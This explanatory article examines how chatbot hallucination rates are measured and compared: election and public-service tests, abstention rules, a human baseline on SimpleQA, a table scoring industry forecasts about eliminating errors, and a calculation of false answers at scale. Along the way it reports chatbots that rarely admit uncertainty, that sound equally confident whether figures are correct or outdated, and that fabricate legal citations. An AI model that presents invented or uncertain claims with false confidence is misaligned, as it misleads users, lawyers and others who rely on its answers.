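The two rows on elections come from Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots. It put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and had its own AI model grade the answers, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* and The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The failure rate rises from 36% to 90% when bias and poor sources also count as failures. Readers who care only about false statements can therefore reach the opposite conclusion about how far engineering has come from readers who care about careless speech. Forum AI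 sells evaluation, and its judgement of what counts as bias is open to dispute.

Longer answers also have more chances to contain an error. If an election answer contains ten factual claims and the errors are independent, an error rate of 36% per answer corresponds to about 4.4% per claim. Real errors cluster, so the true rate per claim could be higher. Still, most of the apparent gap between a good score on short questions and a poor one on long answers can come from scoring whole answers instead of individual claims.

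Leading models with search score so close to the maximum on SimpleQA that the test can no longer measure much improvement. Designers of new tests respond by choosing harder questions, so a newer test can show a higher error rate even as models get better.

The treatment of abstentions causes the most confusion. Voss writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of a set of open-domain questions. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis gave one version of that model a hallucination rate of 22%, but this rate excludes the questions the model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining. If the model got half of the questions right, it answered 11% of all the questions wrongly.

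The AA-Omniscience prompt also includes an instruction that ordinary users don't give, which is that declining is better than a wrong answer. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested chatbots with more than 22,000 prompts about taxes, benefits and other public services. The chatbots rarely admitted that they didn't know, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. One of the models was Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had one of the lower hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience in 2025. The institute used mostly small or older models, so its result may not hold for Carbon or Argon. Still, a model that abstains in a test may not do so when someone just types a question.

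### Comparison with people

Amodei's comparison is difficult to check because few studies put the same questions to people and models under the same conditions. SimpleQA, a test OpenAI built in 2024, provides a rough baseline. OpenAI had an additional person answer 1,000 of the questions with web access, and 94.4% of that person's answers matched the reference answers. About half of the mismatches were due to faulty questions. GPT-5, released in 2025, reached 95.1% with search, so it was about as accurate as a careful person with web access on short questions that anyone can look up.

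That person was not an expert and could not decline, and the two figures come from different samples, so a difference of less than one percentage point is not meaningful. The comparison also does not cover longer work. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, chatbots' summaries of medical articles broadened the conclusions much more often than specialists' summaries did. Amodei's claim is roughly right for looking up a date but wrong for those summaries, though the models in that study are now old.

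People also make mistakes in ways that others have learned to expect. A pharmacist who is unsure usually hesitates or reaches for a reference book. Morris complains that the chatbots sound the same whether a figure is correct or outdated.

### Which forecasts held

| Forecast | Kind of claim | Deadline | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023, in Fortune's wording | Lower rate | Mid-2025 | Broadly right, but he named no figure |
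| Altman, 2023, in Basheer's wording | Elimination | Mid-2025 | Missed |
| Suleyman, 2023 | Near-elimination | 2025 | Missed on hard questions, arguable on easy ones with search |
| Former Google researcher, 2024 | Solvable | April 2025 | No agreed solution appeared |
| Amodei, 2025 | Fewer errors than people | None | Plausible for short questions, not for summaries |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Avoidable in principle | None | Open, with growing support |
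| Huang, 2026 | Already eliminated | None | False |
| LeCun and Marcus | No cure without a new design | None | Not refuted |

Optimists have done well at predicting that error rates would fall, but badly at predicting that errors would be eliminated. Suleyman's forecast is the hardest to judge because "largely" could mean almost anything. At the end of 2025, the best-scoring models on AA-Omniscience still answered more than 30% of the questions wrong, which is difficult to reconcile with his forecast. The error rate on typical prompts with search, about one answer in twenty, is closer to what he predicted.

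The sceptics' unbroken record is less impressive than it looks, because the claim that no current system will ever be perfect stays true however much systems improve, unless one becomes perfect. GPT-5 made far fewer major errors than o3 in full-length responses without the redesign LeCun had called for, although his compounding argument implies that long answers should remain unreliable. Google also appears to have achieved Carbon's results with a language model that stops when it should, rather than with a new kind of system.

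### A low rate and many answers

A survey by the consumer organisation Which? found that 51% of British adults, more than 25 million people, use AI to search for information, as TechRound reports. For illustration, suppose that each of them asks one factual question a week and that 4.8% of the answers contain a major error, as in OpenAI's test of GPT-5. Then

$$25{,}000{,}000 \times 0.048 = 1{,}200{,}000$$

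answers a week contain a major error, in one country. If engineers cut the rate to one in a thousand, 25,000 would remain. Neither figure is an estimate of harm, because many errors are trivial and some users check.

The number of false answers can grow even as the error rate falls, if use grows fast enough. If the rate halves while the number of questions triples, false answers rise by half. Court filings may be an example. Voss reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Voss is not a reliable source for figures, and better detection and the tracker's growing reputation probably explain part of the increase. But an increase is plausible even though newer models invent fewer references, because many more lawyers now use them and have less reason to check each citation after seeing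 many correct ones.
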